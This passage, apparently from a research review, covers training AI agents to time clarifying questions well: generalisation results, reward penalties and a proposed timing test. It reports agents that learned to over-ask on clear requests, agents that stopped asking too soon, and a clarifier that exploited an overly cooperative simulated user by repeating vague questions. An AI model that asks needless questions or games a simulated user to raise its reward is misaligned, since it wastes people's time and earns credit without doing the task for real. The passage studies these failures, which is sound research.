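Training that teaches judgment and not just a habit should also work on tasks the agent hasn't practiced. Huang and colleagues trained an agent on trip planning and one puzzle game, then tested it in two other settings. On a game of twenty questions, it scored 57.7, compared with 49.1 for the untrained model and 54.9 for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Trinh and colleagues rewarded individual requests for help and added a condition that stops an agent from doing well by never asking. Training on database tasks improved the agent's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

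Wu and colleagues' results are more mixed. After training on programming, their model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a reading test, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If failing to ask when a question is ambiguous is as bad as asking when it is clear, the trained model makes better decisions only when more than a third of questions are ambiguous, so it would do worse than the original for users who usually say what they want.

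The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a general assistant. When training included tasks in which a simulated user held back information, the model began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers added penalties for needless follow-up questions and for clarifying instead of answering, which reduced both. This reduction doesn't show that the model still asked the useful questions.

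### What the rewards teach by mistake

Asking too many questions can do harm even when the time spent answering them isn't counted. As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, average success rose from about 15% to over 21% and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because irrelevant exchanges distracted the agent.

One solution is to charge only for unnecessary questions. *SAAS* (2026) does this for web searches, with a penalty for each search when the model could have answered without searching and none when it needed to search. People differ from search engines in that even a necessary question takes up their time. *PACT* (2026), which trains a household assistant, therefore charges c for every question:

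| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − c | −c |
| Don't ask | −1 | 1 |

If a question is needed with probability p and the penalty for asking is c, asking earns an average reward of p − c and not asking earns 1 − 2p. The assistant should ask when p is above (1 + c) ÷ 3, which is 40% when c is 0.2. This threshold is the same for a question about a favorite mug as for one about a food allergy, because the reward penalizes every missed question equally.

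An agent can also learn to stop too soon. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training with patient and impatient simulated users. With a patient user and a fixed number of questions, training added about 50 points to the model's score for recovering the value of the missing information. When the models could decide when to stop, they asked fewer questions and missed details they could have obtained. The model trained with a patient user got 1.9 fewer answers, and the one trained with an impatient user got 4.8 fewer, even though the user in this test was patient.

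The simulated user can distort what the agent learns to ask. Deng and colleagues' first simulated customer was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of the goal when asked a vague question such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The clarifier learned to repeat such questions. The researchers then trained it with a stricter customer that answers them with "No, that's all." This stopped the repetition, but it also teaches the model that open questions are useless. For the coffee arm, an open question may be the only way to find out about the stack of papers.

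Zhang and colleagues used one program to play the user in training and another in testing, partly so that the model wouldn't adapt to a single program. Huang and colleagues used the same language model for both, so some of their agent's skill may be specific to that simulated user.

None of these penalties depends on what the person is doing when the question arrives. Dai and colleagues' score subtracts 0.02 whether the user is waiting at the keyboard or in a meeting. Wu and colleagues penalize the amount of text, so a question that needs a one-word answer gets a small penalty even if it interrupts an hour of concentrated work. *IntentRL* (2026) gives a message full marks for form if it contains one question, half marks for two and none for more. That keeps messages easy to read, but it discourages an agent from combining questions, even though combining them can save a busy person several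 interruptions.

### A test of timing

Existing tasks and methods are enough to test whether an agent can learn good timing. The researchers could start with incomplete tasks that are labeled by the kind of missing information, as Pu and colleagues' are, and mix in complete ones so that not asking is sometimes right. During training, the reward would be

reward = value of the result − interruption − time to answer − discarded work

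Suppose a correct quarterly report earns 10 points and a wrong one earns 0, and the agent guesses the right kind of quarter 60% of the time. An interruption subtracts 1 point, the answer subtracts 0.2, and each action the agent has to redo subtracts 0.1.

| Agent's choice | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before building | 10 − 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Ask after six actions that depend on the quarters | 10 − 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 | 8.56 |
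| Never ask | 0.6 × 10 | 6.0 |

This calculation assumes the agent can fully repair its work after a late answer. If it can't, the value of the result falls too.

The kind of missing information affects several of these terms. If the agent can find the right customer table by itself 95% of the time, searching is worth 9.5, so the agent shouldn't ask. A user can say "CSV" at once but may need five minutes to find an account number, so the time to answer should vary too. The penalty for an interruption should depend on whether the user is already talking to the agent.

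The penalty for work already done has to apply to discarded work, not to late questions. If a question carried an extra penalty of 1 for every action the agent had taken, asking after six actions would be worth 2.8, and the agent would do better to deliver a report without asking, even with a 40% chance of being wrong.

The researchers could train four copies of one model on the same tasks. The first would have no penalty for asking questions, the second a fixed penalty, and the third the varying penalties described above. The fourth would have the same varying penalties in random order, so that they were unrelated to the situation. If the fourth copy did as well as the third, the benefit would have come from some other effect of the penalties, not from learning when questions carry a larger penalty.

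Running the same task with and without a question, as Huang and colleagues do, could show what each question adds at different stages, such as before the agent reads the files, after it reads them and after its first edit.

The test should then measure four outcomes on new tasks:

- Success: whether the result meets all the user's requirements, including the unstated ones.
- Wasted work: how many actions the agent undid or replaced after an answer.
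- Needless questions: how often the agent does equally well from the same point without asking.
- Users' effort: how long real people take to answer and return to what they were doing, and how demanding they find it.

For the last measure, people should be busy with their own tasks when the questions arrive. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% would take about 385 separate tasks for each copy of the model, far more than in the experiments that controlled when an agent got its answer. Running all four copies on the same tasks would reduce that number.

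Researchers have already tried several parts of this test separately.

| Part of the test | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Different kinds of missing information at different times | Gulati and colleagues, without training |
| The same task with and without a question | Huang and colleagues, usually with no cost for asking |
| Separate decisions for goals and details | *PACT*, with the same form of reward for both |
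| Users with different amounts of patience | *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, with simulated users |
| Real users' time | Wu and colleagues, with people who were already giving the agent their attention |
| A charge for discarded work | None of these training methods |
| Interruptions of real users who are busy with something else | None of these training methods |
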